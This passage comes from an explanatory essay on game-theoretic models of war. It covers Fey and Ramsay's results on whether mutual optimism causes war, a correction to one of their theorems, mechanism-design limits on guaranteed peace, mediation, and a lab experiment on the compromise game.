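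The inference still doubles the range of types that attack, but higher costs now reduce the chance of war, and nobody attacks when the cost is 0.125 or more. The near-certain war in the dice game therefore depends on small advantages being decisive, but wars without mutual optimism can occur even when they aren't. At a cost of 0.10, neither side is optimistic in almost half of the wars.

### A mutually optimistic pair that stays at peace

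In the dice game, restraint is always a sign of weakness, but Fey and Ramsay's first example shows that the other side's restraint can also be bad news for a side considering an attack.

The two countries have an even split and a secret about a new military technology. Fey and Ramsay suggest poison gas or the tank in the First World War, or drones in the early 1990s. An armed country can use the technology to attack. A shielded country cannot, but has a good defence against it, such as gas masks. An unequipped country has neither. The three types are equally likely, and each country knows only its own. (Fey and Ramsay call them A, B and C, and offer the story only to make the numbers plausible.) With a cost of war of 0.05, their chances are:

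| Type | Chance against an armed country | Chance against a shielded country | Chance against an unequipped country | Naive estimate | War is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.567 | 0.517 |
| Shielded | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.567 | 0.517 |
| Unequipped | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.367 | 0.317 |

The settlement is worth 0.50, so armed and shielded countries are both optimistic, and by exactly the same amount. Yet only armed countries attack.

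An unequipped country never has better than even odds, so it always holds back. An armed country can therefore count on some of the opponents that hold back being unequipped, and it wins 90% of wars against them. That makes attacking worthwhile even if every shielded opponent holds back too. Because armed countries attack, a shielded country knows that an opponent that holds back is not armed. It has only even odds against the remaining opponents, so war would be worth 0.45 to it, and it keeps the settlement.

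The shielded country's optimism is accurate, since it would win 56.7% of its wars if it fought everyone. But its advantage lies entirely in wars against armed countries, which will attack it anyway. By waiting, it gets 0.65 from each of those wars and 0.50 from everyone else, for an average of 0.55, compared with 0.517 if it attacked everyone.

| | B is armed | B is shielded | B is unequipped |
|---|---|---|---|
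| A is armed | War, both optimistic | War, both optimistic | War, only A optimistic |
| A is shielded | War, both optimistic | Peace, both optimistic | Peace, only A optimistic |
| A is unequipped | War, only B optimistic | Peace, only B optimistic | Peace, neither optimistic |

War occurs in five of the nine pairs. In two of the five, one side is pessimistic, so mutual optimism is not necessary for war. It is not sufficient either, because two shielded countries are both optimistic and stay at peace. In Fey and Ramsay's game, one country chooses first and the other responds if the first has held back. They prove that the game has only this equilibrium for any cost below 1/15, so these outcomes don't depend on a choice among equilibria.

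In 2011, Fey and Ramsay explained the point with an analogy in which two graduate students share an office and either can switch on the light. If the light is sometimes on when only one student is in, the presence of both cannot explain it. The analogy fits the war between an armed and an unequipped country. It fits the two shielded countries less well, since they would correspond to both students being in with the light off. Optimism is still a fairly good guide to war in this example. Pairs with two optimists fight three times out of four, pairs with one optimist fight half the time, and the pair with none stays at peace.

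The result also depends partly on the fixed settlement. When an armed country meets an unequipped one, war is worth 0.85 to the first and 0.05 to the second. Both would prefer a settlement that gave the armed country 0.90 to war, but the rules don't allow one. This setup is a fair test of the simple idea that two governments fight because each expects more from war than from what it has now. Slantchev and Tarar would not regard it as a test of their explanation, which is about governments that can make concessions but offer too little.

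A different fixed split would not bring lasting peace. Each side would need a share of at least 0.517, because with less, its armed and shielded types would attack an opponent that never attacks. The two shares would then add up to more than the whole prize.

### Pessimists who fight because they expect an attack

Fey and Ramsay's second example has no optimists. One country in three is vulnerable, meaning it has a weakness that an opponent can exploit, and the rest are sound. (Fey and Ramsay divide the sound countries into two types, but the two have identical odds.) A sound country beats a vulnerable one 65% of the time, and countries of the same kind have even odds. The settlement is again an even split, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.10.

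| Type | Probability | Naive estimate of its chance | War is worth, on the naive estimate | War is worth against a vulnerable opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2/3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Vulnerable | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Every type prefers the settlement on its naive estimate, which ignores anything the opponent's restraint might reveal. If no type attacks, restraint reveals nothing, so the naive estimates are the right ones to use and both countries remain at peace.

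But suppose each country expects sound opponents to attack. An opponent that holds back must then be vulnerable, and a sound country expects 0.55 from fighting it. So sound countries attack, as expected. Vulnerable countries hold back because they have only a 50% chance of winning even against each other. War breaks out unless both countries are vulnerable, so its probability is 8/9.

In four of the nine equally likely pairs, two sound countries fight at even odds for a prize they had already divided evenly. Each attacks hoping its opponent is vulnerable. Both types do worse in this equilibrium than in the peaceful one, where each would get 0.50. A sound country averages 0.45 and a vulnerable one 0.33. But a sound country that held back alone would average only 0.43, because sound opponents would still attack it.

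Fey and Ramsay point out that the standard methods for discarding implausible equilibria do not remove this equilibrium, because every type strictly prefers what it is doing. That makes it harder to dismiss than the equilibrium in which all dice players fight, but it does not make it likely. There is also a peaceful equilibrium that everyone prefers, which is a good reason for caution about the 8/9. In 2011 Fey and Ramsay wrote that the second example has less optimism and a higher probability of war than the first. In 2019 they wrote, more carefully, that it has an equilibrium with a higher probability of war. In the peaceful equilibrium, its probability of war is lower than in the first example.

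How easily could two countries end up in the warlike equilibrium? A sound country should attack only if it thinks that sound opponents are likely enough to attack. Let h be the share of sound opponents that hold back. Since there are two sound countries for every vulnerable one, the chance of beating an opponent that holds back is

(0.50 × 2h + 0.65) / (2h + 1).

Attacking pays if this is more than 0.50 + c, which means that h must be below (0.15 − c)/(2c).

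| Cost of war to each side | War is worth to a sound country, on its naive estimate | Share of sound opponents that must attack before attacking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.49 | 25% |
| 0.08 | 0.47 | 56% |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 75% |
| 0.14 | 0.41 | 96% |

At a cost of 0.14, a sound country attacks only if it is almost certain that others like it will attack. At 0.06, a modest suspicion is enough. Above 0.15, no level of suspicion justifies an attack. Sound countries are optimistic when the cost is below 0.05, and the peaceful equilibrium then does not exist. The example is most worrying when countries are only slightly pessimistic, because a small fear of attack can then lead them to war.

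The even split matters here too. Suppose the settlement gives A 0.60 and B 0.40, and war still lowers each side's payoff by 0.10. A never attacks, because even a war against a vulnerable B is worth at most 0.55 to it. B therefore learns nothing from A's restraint. A sound B attacks because its naive estimate of war's value is 0.45, more than its 0.40 share. War then occurs two times in three, and B's unilateral optimism causes it. Moving a tenth of the prize from B to A removes both the peaceful equilibrium and the war between pessimists.

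A defender of the optimism explanation could object to the word "pessimist". A sound country attacks because it expects 0.55 from fighting an opponent that has held back, which is more than the settlement gives it. If optimism meant expecting to gain from the war that one's own attack would start, two sound countries that attacked each other would both be optimistic. That definition is possible, but it makes optimism depend on what each country expects the other to do, and almost every deliberate attacker would meet it. The traditional explanation starts from what governments know about their armies and allies, but in this example the same private information about strength leads to peace or to war, depending on whether each country expects the other to attack.

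### Other reasons for holding back

These examples assume that a country's strength is its only secret, which makes restraint unusually revealing. Debs points out that countries also attack out of resolve, and that opponents have reason to discount public predictions of a quick victory. A leader fighting out of resolve will still prefer to cite good military prospects, because that protects his honour and encourages his troops.

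Debs makes this argument about decisions to attack, but it also applies to restraint. A strong country with little interest in the dispute may leave its neighbour alone, and a weak one that cares a great deal may attack. So an opponent that holds back may be weak or merely indifferent.

In the second example, the war can be ruled out if even a small share of sound countries never attack, for reasons unrelated to their strength. If that share is a quarter, at least one in three of the opponents that hold back is sound. With a cost of 0.10, a sound country's chance of winning against an opponent that holds back is then at most 0.60, so attacking is worth no more than the settlement. If the share is more than a quarter, peace is the only equilibrium. With a cost of 0.06, the share would have to be more than three-quarters.

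## What holds in every game in which one side can start the war?

The technology example and the example without optimists both depend on a few chosen numbers. Fey and Ramsay also prove general results for games in which either side can start a war and neither can change the terms of peace.

These games keep most of the 2007 theorem's assumptions, including a common prior, costly war and a settlement that divides the whole prize on terms that do not depend on either side's actions. But each side now has an action that brings war whatever the other does, and at least one pair of actions brings peace. The results cover pure strategies, in which neither side chooses its action at random.

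The proofs are easier to follow in terms of what each side gains from war. Write gA for A's payoff from war in a given state minus its share of the settlement, so that gA = pA − cA − sA, and define gB in the same way. A type is optimistic if its average gain, over all the states it considers possible, is above zero. The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares, so in every state

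gA + gB = −(cA + cB).

Therefore, at most one side can gain from war in any given state. Both can be optimistic only if at least one of them doesn't know the true state.

### One optimistic type rules out certain peace

Fey and Ramsay prove that every pure-strategy equilibrium carries some risk of war if and only if at least one type of one country is optimistic.

If some type is optimistic, no equilibrium is peaceful. In a peaceful equilibrium the other side would never attack, so a type that attacked would get its naive estimate of what war is worth. An optimistic type prefers that to the settlement, so it would attack. If no type is optimistic, there is a peaceful equilibrium in which both sides always take the actions that bring peace. A type that switched to attacking would again get its naive estimate, which is no better than the settlement, so it has no reason to switch. There may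 also be equilibria with war, as the war between sound countries showed.

The risk of war can be very small. Suppose A is certain to win in one crisis in a thousand and has even odds in the rest, B cannot tell which kind of crisis it is in, and the settlement is an even split. A attacks when it is certain to win, and otherwise both sides can hold back, so war occurs in one crisis in a thousand.

The optimistic type may not be the one that attacks. An illustration is the technology example, in which each country is armed, shielded or unequipped, with an armed country's chance of beating an unequipped one reduced from 0.90 to 0.84. War still lowers each side's payoff by 0.05, and the settlement is still an even split.

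| Type | War is worth, on the naive estimate | War is worth against opponents that hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 0.497 | 0.520 | attacks |
| Shielded | 0.517 | 0.450 | holds back |
| Unequipped | 0.337 | 0.450 | holds back |

Only shielded countries are optimistic now, and they never attack, but their optimism is why there is no equilibrium in which everyone holds back. If everyone were expected to hold back, shielded countries would attack. Any opponent that held back would then be armed or unequipped, so attacking would be worthwhile for armed countries too. Once armed countries attack, shielded countries do better to wait. There are two equilibria in pure strategies, one in which only armed countries attack and one in which everyone does. In the first, war occurs in five of the nine pairs, those that include an armed country. Both sides are optimistic only when both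 are shielded, and that pair stays at peace.

### War never occurs only between optimists

The next theorem is that in every pure-strategy equilibrium in which war occurs, it occurs in at least one state where the two sides are not both optimistic.

To prove this, let W be the set of states in which there is war, and assume that both sides are optimistic in all of them. Consider a type of A that is sometimes at war. It may be at peace in other states that it cannot tell apart from these, because B attacks in some and holds back in others. In that case, attacking would have changed the outcome only in the peaceful states. Since A held back, its average gain from war across those states must be zero or less. But A is optimistic, so its average gain across all the states it considers possible is above zero. Its average gain across the states with war must therefore be above zero.

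This is true of every type of A that is ever at war, so it is also true on average over all of W. The same reasoning applies to B:

E[gA | W] > 0 and E[gB | W] > 0.

Adding these gives a positive number on the left. But the two gains add up to −(cA + cB) in every state, so

0 > E[cA + cB | W].

The two sides would have to gain on average from the fighting itself. Since the fighting harms each of them, the assumption must be false.

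The contradiction would still hold if war had no costs, because the argument would then imply that zero is less than zero. The 2007 proof needed costs above zero because a side in those games might fight when it was indifferent between war and the settlement, whereas an optimistic side strictly prefers war. The new proof also does not require war to be a public event. A country that holds back may not know whether its opponent is about to attack, and the step about peaceful states covers that case.

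The original technology example, with the 0.90 restored, shows the proof at work. These are A's gains from war in each state:

| | B is armed | B is shielded | B is unequipped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is armed | −0.05 | −0.25 | +0.35 | +0.017 |
| A is shielded | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.017 |
| A is unequipped | −0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.183 |

An armed country is optimistic only because it might meet an unequipped one. Suppose armed countries fought only armed and shielded opponents, so that both sides were optimistic in every war. An armed country would lose 0.15 on average in these wars. It would also know that any opponent that held back was unequipped, so it would attack and gain 0.35 in a war about which its opponent was not optimistic.

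Fey and Ramsay prove only that at least one war with exactly one optimist exists, but their inequalities also give a minimum frequency for such wars. A's total gain from the wars it enters optimistically is above zero, and the same is true of B. When both are optimistic, they lose cA + cB between them, so the optimists' gains in wars with exactly one optimist must more than offset these losses. In each of those wars, the optimist can gain at most the other side's share minus its own cost of fighting. With an even split and a cost of c to each side, there must be more than 2c/(0.5 − c) wars with one optimist for every war with two. For every hundred wars with two optimists, that means more than 4 wars with one optimist when c is 0.01, more than 22 when it is 0.05, and more than 50 when it is 0.10.

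When war reduces payoffs only slightly, then, the exceptions can be rare. Suppose 97% of countries are strong and 3% are weak, a strong country always beats a weak one, countries of equal strength have even odds, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.01. A strong country's naive estimate of its payoff from war is 0.505, slightly more than an even split. Strong countries attack and weak ones hold back. Both sides are optimistic in 94% of the wars, and only one is in the other 6%.

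### Leaders who ignore bad news

Fey and Ramsay say that the same conclusion holds for some leaders who reason carelessly. As in their 2007 paper, they assume that these leaders never rule out the true state (they are "nondeluded") and that the leaders' information is nested. Their example is a ruler who would recognise an imminent victory but never a certain defeat.

The theorem is incorrect as they state it, because these two conditions are not enough. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, studied when people who process information badly would bet against each other. To rule out such bets in equilibrium, he needed a further condition called "knowing that you know", which requires that whatever an agent can rule out in one state, it can also rule out in every other state it considers possible in that first state.

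One of his examples of an agent who violates this condition is also a counterexample to the theorem about war. Suppose three states are equally likely, B has no private information, the settlement is an even split, and war costs each side 0.05.

| State | A's true chance of winning | States A considers possible | A's estimate of war's value | B's estimate of war's value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
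| 1 | 0.10 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.383 | 0.517 | Peace |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2, 3 | 0.550 | 0.517 | War |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.383 | 0.517 | Peace |

A attacks only in state 2. If A holds back, the state is 1 or 3, where B wins half the time on average. War would then be worth 0.45 to B, so B holds back despite its optimism. War therefore occurs only in state 2, where both sides are optimistic. A is nondeluded and its information is nested, so the example meets Fey and Ramsay's conditions and contradicts their conclusion.

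A's mistake is that in state 2 it rules out state 1 but considers state 3 possible, even though in state 3 it would not rule out state 1. Fey and Ramsay's proof reuses the step in which A's average gain over the peaceful states it considers possible is zero or less. That step fails in state 2, because the only peaceful state A considers possible there is state 3, where it would gain 0.35. Adding Geanakoplos's condition repairs the proof. He proved that an agent that meets all three conditions never does worse on average by acting on its information than by ignoring it, which gives the inequality the proof needs.

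The corrected theorem does not cover everyone who ignores bad news. Geanakoplos describes an agent who receives two reports, remembers every good one and forgets every bad one. If only the first report is good, the agent thinks the second might be good too. If only the second is good, the agent thinks the first might be. These two sets of possibilities overlap where both reports are good, but neither contains the other, so the information is not nested. An agent who forgets the reports in a fixed order, always the later before the earlier, would have nested information.

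Suppose A forgets bad reports in this way, at least one report is always good, and A wins only if both reports are good. A then makes the same mistake as in the four-state example that Fey and Ramsay used in 2007 to show why they needed nesting. Without that example's fourth state, both sides are optimistic in every state and always fight, so every war occurs with mutual optimism.

### What happens if one side learns everything

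Fey and Ramsay also claim that if one side had full information, there would have to be war in any state in which both sides are optimistic, including one in which they otherwise stay at peace. They offer no proof, but the claim can be proved from the gains from war.

Suppose A always learns the true state and B knows this. If B is going to hold back, A attacks only in states where it does not lose by fighting. B would lose in all of those states, because the two sides' gains from war add up to less than zero. B's choice matters only where A holds back, so B can ignore the states where A attacks, which raises its average gain from fighting. B was already optimistic, so it attacks, and there is war in every state that B cannot tell apart from the true one.

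Two shielded countries illustrate this. In the original technology example, a shielded B holds back because armed opponents will attack it anyway, hoping it is unequipped. But an armed A that knows B is shielded holds back, because it would win only 30% of the time. War with an armed A is still worth 0.65 to B, but now B must start it. B cannot tell which kind of opponent it faces, so it has to attack all of them or none. Attacking is worth 0.517 on average, so B attacks, even when A is shielded too.

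Working through the other pairs in the same way gives the following results, leaving out equilibria in which countries fight only because they are certain that the other side will attack:

| Who knows both countries' types | Pairs at war, out of nine | Average payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 5 | 0.472 |
| A only | 7 | 0.461 |
| Both countries | 4 | 0.478 |

Informing A alone makes war more likely and leaves both countries worse off, including A. Informing both makes war less likely than informing neither.

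The claim depends on B knowing that A is informed. If a shielded A secretly learned that B was also shielded, A would expect 0.45 from war and hold back. B would still expect armed opponents to attack, so it would hold back too, and the peace would last. When B does know, war breaks out because B responds to a change in what A would have done if it had been armed.

Fey and Ramsay describe the change as one from mutual to unilateral optimism and conclude that war is associated with unilateral optimism. That description is accurate if the informed side would lose from war, since it then stops being optimistic. If the informed side would gain, both sides still meet Fey and Ramsay's formal definition of optimism. At least one side always stands to lose, so that side can be the one informed. But informing it changes both countries' plans across many states of the world, which makes it a poor test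 of what mutual optimism contributed in any one of them.

### Does a cause have to be necessary?

In 2011 Fey and Ramsay concluded from these results that mutual optimism is not a valid explanation for war. In their analogy, the light in the shared office is on because one student is there, not because both are. War also occurs in the example where neither side is optimistic.

They described being necessary and being sufficient as "two basic requirements of causality". Slantchev and Tarar gave a reason to apply this test when they wrote that mutual optimism "entirely determines" whether war occurs in their model. But the test is too strict for causes in general. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though some people who have never smoked get it and most smokers do not.

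Unilateral optimism would also fail the test, although Fey and Ramsay call it "a more important marker for war". When a shielded country meets an unequipped one, exactly one side is optimistic and there is no war. Sound countries can fight when neither side is optimistic. Fey and Ramsay argue that if unilateral optimism is possible, there must be some risk of war. The same is true of mutual optimism, because whenever both sides are optimistic, at least one is.

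It helps to separate four claims that people might make about mutual optimism. The table shows how the results for fixed terms bear on each:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| War occurs only when both sides are optimistic | False in every game in which rational sides sometimes fight |
| War always occurs when both sides are optimistic | False in the technology example, true in the dice game |
| War is more likely when both sides are optimistic | True in some games and false in others |
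| Mutual optimism was part of the cause of a particular war | Not settled by the theorems |

The technology example and its altered version show why no general theorem could establish the third claim. In the original, pairs of optimists fight three times out of four, and other pairs fight two times out of five. In the altered version, where an armed country has a 0.84 chance of beating an unequipped one, the only pair of optimists stays at peace, while five of the other eight pairs fight. In 2011 Fey and Ramsay called mutual optimism and war "just coincidental". In 2019 they wrote that the relationship seen in some cases may be coincidental, and the theorems support only this weaker claim. The strength of the relationship in practice depends on which secrets governments keep and how common each type is.

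To judge whether mutual optimism helped cause a particular war, we can ask what would have happened if one side had been less optimistic. Suppose two strong countries attack each other in the game where 97% of countries are strong. If one of them had been weak, the other would still have attacked. Neither side's optimism was necessary for the war, so their mutual optimism explains no more than one side's optimism would. The office light is therefore a good analogy for this war, even though 94% of the wars in the game are between optimists. We could already tell from the rules that the analogy fits, because either side can attack alone and neither can offer better terms.

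In Slantchev and Tarar's ultimatum game, the war depends on the optimism of both sides, because there would have been peace if A had thought B was probably strong, or if B had been weak. Mutual optimism is therefore part of that war's cause, even if other wars start in other ways.

*Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) models war between unequal opponents and applies the model to the Pacific War of 1941 to 1945. The stronger country makes a harsh offer, hoping that its opponent is too weak to survive the first battle and that no concessions will ever be needed. The weaker country refuses, hoping that it will survive that battle and that the stronger country will have too little resolve to continue. Both can be optimistic because they are uncertain about different things. If the model fits 1941, a less hopeful United States might have offered more, or a less hopeful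 Japan might have accepted less. Fey and Ramsay's theorems for games with fixed terms cannot rule this out, because neither country can make a better offer in those games.

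## Can any negotiating procedure guarantee peace when each side may leave and attack?

Under fixed terms, a country that dislikes its share can only accept it or attack. Countries that can exchange offers, hold a conference or call in a mediator might do better. There are too many such procedures to check one at a time, but in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay prove results that hold for all of them. They call their method "game-free" because it does not depend on who makes offers or in what order. The political scientist Jeffrey Banks had used it in 1990 for crises in which only one side has private information.

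### A floor under every settlement

Each side can leave the talks and attack, so any procedure must give each type at least what it expects from war. In the take-it-or-leave-it model, for example, B can always refuse the offer, and A can always demand the whole prize. The 2007 games do not meet this condition, because one side can hold the other to a settlement that the other likes less than war.

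The method also relies on the revelation principle, a result of the economist Roger Myerson. The outcome of any equilibrium of any procedure can be reproduced if each side truthfully reports its type to a computer, which then makes the moves that this type would have made. Neither side has a reason to lie, because a weak side that gained by reporting that it was strong could also have gained in the original talks by negotiating as a strong side does. To show that no procedure can guarantee peace, it is therefore enough to show that no procedure with truthful reports can.

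### When only the costs are secret

Suppose both sides know that A would win a war with probability p, and each side's only secret is what war would cost it. Fey and Ramsay's example is Britain in the 1930s, which knew a fair amount about Germany's armaments but not how far Hitler would go. In this case, giving A a share p of what is in dispute and B the remaining 1 − p is better than war for both, because fighting would bring each side the same share on average, minus its costs. An arbitrator could propose this division without knowing anything about the costs.

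So uncertainty about costs never makes war unavoidable. In the earlier example where war cost B either 0.1 or 0.4, both sides would have preferred an even split to fighting. War broke out half the time because the negotiating procedure was an ultimatum from A.

But A would have preferred its ultimatum, which was worth 0.65 to it on average, to an even split, which would have given it 0.50. More generally, Fey and Kenkel (2019) prove in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* that when only one side has private information, no procedure gives the other side more than its best ultimatum does. So even if a peaceful procedure exists, the side with the power to choose may prefer one that risks war.

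### When strength is secret

Now suppose both sides know the costs, but each side's strength is secret. In 1973, according to Fey and Ramsay, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

Let each side be strong or weak with equal probability, independently of the other. A strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and two sides of the same strength have even odds. A strong side's naive estimate of its chance of winning is 0.65, the average of 0.5 and 0.8, and a weak side's is 0.35. War reduces each side's payoff by c.

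If some procedure makes peace certain, side A must expect the same share whether it is strong or weak. If a strong A got better terms, a weak A could get them too by negotiating exactly as a strong one does. Posing as strong normally risks war, but not under a procedure that guarantees peace.

That common share must be at least what a strong A expects from war, given anything it may have learned about B from the terms on offer. Averaged over everything A might learn, its expected war payoff is its naive estimate, 0.65 − c. The naive estimate applies here, unlike in the games where restraint or consent revealed an opponent's strength, because a side that attacked when peace was otherwise certain would meet strong and weak opponents in their usual proportions.

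The same reasoning applies to B. The two shares cannot add up to more than the whole prize, so

(0.65 − c) + (0.65 − c) ≤ 1, or c ≥ 0.15.

If war costs each side 0.10, each strong type must get at least 0.55 to accept peace. These minimum shares add up to 1.10, more than the total of 1 available to divide, so no procedure can guarantee peace. If war costs each side 0.15, the minimum shares add up to exactly 1, and an even split is just enough for both sides.

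If x is a strong side's chance of beating a weak one, the condition becomes

cA + cB ≥ x − 0.5.

Peace can be certain only if the total cost of war is at least as large as the edge that strength gives.

Fey and Ramsay's own condition, which covers types that vary continuously, requires the total cost to be at least the strongest A's chance of winning minus the strongest B's chance of losing. In the two-type example that is 0.65 − 0.35, or 0.30, which agrees with a cost of 0.15 to each side. (An earlier paper of theirs describes the threshold in words as the difference between the strongest types' chances of winning, which would be zero here, but gives the same formula.) They also prove that stronger types can expect to do better than weaker ones only if there is some risk of war.

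*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu 2021) extends the condition to leaders who do not bear the full cost of war. If each side's leaders bear only half of a cost of 0.15, the smallest share each side will accept rises to 0.575, and an even split no longer satisfies them. The penalties leaders face at home for backing down do not affect whether peace can be guaranteed.

### Are fixed terms to blame?

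At a cost of 0.15, the procedure that works is a fixed division. More generally, if any procedure can guarantee peace, some fixed division can too. Fey and Ramsay prove that peace is possible above their threshold by giving the strongest type of A exactly what it expects from war and B the rest, whatever either side says or does. Bad terms can cause a war, but not because they are fixed.

Peace counts as certain here if the procedure has a peaceful equilibrium, even if it also has other equilibria. At a cost of 0.15, strong sides that expect each other to attack will do so, and war then breaks out three times in four. The sound countries in Fey and Ramsay's example without optimists behave the same way. Under the even split, sides can keep the peace if they expect it, but the split does not ensure that they will expect it.

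If two types could meet whose naive war payoffs add up to more than the prize, no procedure can guarantee peace; otherwise, some procedure can. Such a pair is mutually optimistic by Wittman's definition, and Fey and Ramsay write in *Mechanism design goes to war* (2008) that "this optimism is sufficient to undermine the mechanism" when the costs of war are low enough. A year earlier, they had advised looking elsewhere for the causes of war. They attribute the difference to the rules, since here either side can start a war alone.

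In the example of Slantchev and Tarar's ultimatum game with chances of 0.3 and 0.7, A risked war whenever the probability q of a strong B was below 2/3. The floors add up to more than the prize only when q is below 1/2, and in that range no procedure could have removed the risk of war. When q is between 1/2 and 2/3, a fixed division would have kept the peace, and A risks war only because it prefers to gamble. The wars between pessimists in Fey and Ramsay's later ultimatum games could be avoided in the same way.

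The condition concerns pairs that could meet, however, and the wars need not be between those pairs. Who fights depends on the procedure.

### How far can bargaining reduce the risk?

A procedure that cannot make peace certain may still prevent many wars. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, work out the lowest possible chance of war when each side is either strong or weak. Their model gives the following results for the example above:

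| Cost of war to each side | Strong side's floor | Two floors together | Chance of war with a fixed even split | Lowest chance under any procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.12 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 75% | 17% |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 | none, in the peaceful equilibrium | none |

When war costs each side 0.10, better bargaining prevents two-thirds of the wars. Each side announces whether it is strong. Two weak sides split the prize evenly, a strong side gets 0.70 against a weak one, and two strong sides fight. An honest weak side gets 0.50 against a weak opponent and 0.30 against a strong one, for an average of 0.40. If it claimed to be strong, it would get 0.70 against a weak opponent and 0.10 from a war with a strong one, which also averages 0.40. It therefore has no reason to lie, but it would if two sides claiming to be strong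 were any less likely to fight.

All the wars that remain are between two strong sides, each of which began by expecting 0.55 from war. By the time they fight, each knows the other is strong and expects only 0.40, so both would rather split the prize evenly. They fight because every weak side would have a reason to bluff if the procedure spared two strong sides from war. Mutual optimism makes some risk of war unavoidable here, even though neither side is still optimistic when the war begins.

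### What a mediator can add

At a cost of 0.10, the two sides can achieve the 25% by talking directly. At 0.12, direct talks in which both sides are honest lead to war at least 21% of the time, and a mediator who meets each side in private can reduce this to 17%.

The mediator does it by withholding information. Suppose a strong side faces a weak one. If it knew this, it would insist on 0.68, its payoff from fighting. The mediator recommends 0.68 seven times in nine, and otherwise recommends an even split. The mediator also recommends an even split to a third of the pairs in which both sides are strong. A strong side that hears "even split" therefore thinks its opponent is weak with probability 0.4. War is then worth

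0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.50,

so it is willing to accept. Posing as strong now brings a weak side less, and a smaller threat of war is enough to deter it. The mediator must still be prepared to walk away from the other two-thirds of strong pairs. Hörner and colleagues find that an arbitrator with the power to enforce a settlement, once both sides had agreed to arbitration, could not reduce the risk any further.

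The strong side in this example is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting, which makes the scheme fragile. If even a few weak sides lie, an opponent who reported being strong is on average a little weaker than expected, so the strong side does better to fight. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the idea with a computer that followed the best mediation plan. People were more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to their opponents, but they did not reach peace more often. Their departures from the plan reduced each person's payoff only slightly but caused many more conflicts.

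Confidentiality helps only because a strong side's prospects depend on its opponent's secret. When the secret is the opponent's cost of war, hiding it cannot make anyone more willing to settle. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) shows that a mediator who only carries messages changes nothing in that case. Countries will lie to a mediator who passes on what they say, for the same reasons they lie to each other, and a mediator who passes on nothing is no use. A mediator needs independent information, as Robert Gates had in 1990 when he used American intelligence and war games to persuade India and Pakistan that neither would gain from a war.

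Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, find that mediation can always produce an efficient settlement, a much more hopeful result. But their mediator helps each party discover what a settlement is worth to it, whereas the countries in these models already know their own private information.

### Paying for peace, enforcing it or opening the books

An outsider could add to the prize. At a cost of 0.10, the two sides' floors together exceed the prize by 0.10, so a subsidy of that size would let each side have 0.55. The outsider would have to pay it in every crisis, although two strong sides meet in only a quarter of them. If the cost of war is low and strength is nearly decisive, the subsidy may have to be almost as large as the prize itself. Fey and Ramsay also considered whether a mediator could discourage bluffing by destroying part of the prize when a side claimed to be strong.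 They proved that this never makes it possible to guarantee peace where it was impossible before, since it leaves less to meet the same floors.

Enforcement can help when the two sides' secrets are related. In another of the paper's examples, each side knows its own payoff from war, and the two payoffs add up to less than 1. An enforcer can ask both sides for their payoffs, give each what it reports, and punish both if the reports add up to 1 or more, since at least one side must have lied. This guarantees peace, but only if neither side can attack after hearing the terms. If either can, it will fight rather than take the punishment, and the paper proves that no procedure can then guarantee peace. When the secrets are independent, as in the strong-and-weak example, no combination of reports proves a lie.

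Verified disclosure removes the problem because a weak side cannot pose as strong if inspectors can check. If war costs each side 0.10, two strong sides could then split the prize evenly instead of fighting for 0.40 each. A strong side could take 0.75 from a weak one, which would keep 0.25 instead of the 0.10 it expects from war. Strong sides would want to prove their strength, so any side that refused inspection would look weak.

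But inspection may reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts Slantchev and Tarar's ultimatum game so that inspectors who measure B's army also learn where B is vulnerable to a sneak attack. If a strong B proves its strength, A will offer it only what it expects from war, so B gains nothing from inspection and loses by exposing its weak point. B therefore refuses inspection, and the war happens as before. Disclosure would work if B could disclose only on the condition that A was bound not to exploit what it learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton show how computer programs that can read each other's code might do this.

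## Do people and states reason this way?

The theorems assume that governments correctly infer what an opponent's choice reveals about its strength. Real people may not reason this carefully, and their mistakes can make them too willing to fight when a fight needs both sides' consent, or too reluctant when either side can start one alone.

### A game in which either player can force a fight

Carrillo and Palfrey (2008), in *The Compromise Game*, tested how 56 Princeton students reasoned about restraint. A computer paired the students at random and gave each a secret strength, a whole number from 1 to 100. Each student then chose to fight or retreat. If either chose to fight, the stronger player received 95 points and the weaker received 5. If both retreated, each received a compromise payoff of 50 points in some sessions and 40 in others. A hundred points were worth 60 cents. Everyone played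 40 rounds, with a new opponent and a new strength each time. In half the rounds both players chose at once, and in the other half one player saw the other's choice before responding.

In theory, compromise should collapse, as it did in the version of the dice game where either player could force the contest. Carrillo and Palfrey prove that this happens for any distribution of strengths, even if winning is only slightly better than compromising and losing is a disaster. Their proof assumes that the stronger side always wins.

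The students chose to fight about 60% of the time. In some sessions, nearly a quarter of the games ended in compromise. They fought more often when compromise was worth 40 (64% of choices) than when it was worth 50 (56%), although theory predicts 100% in both cases.

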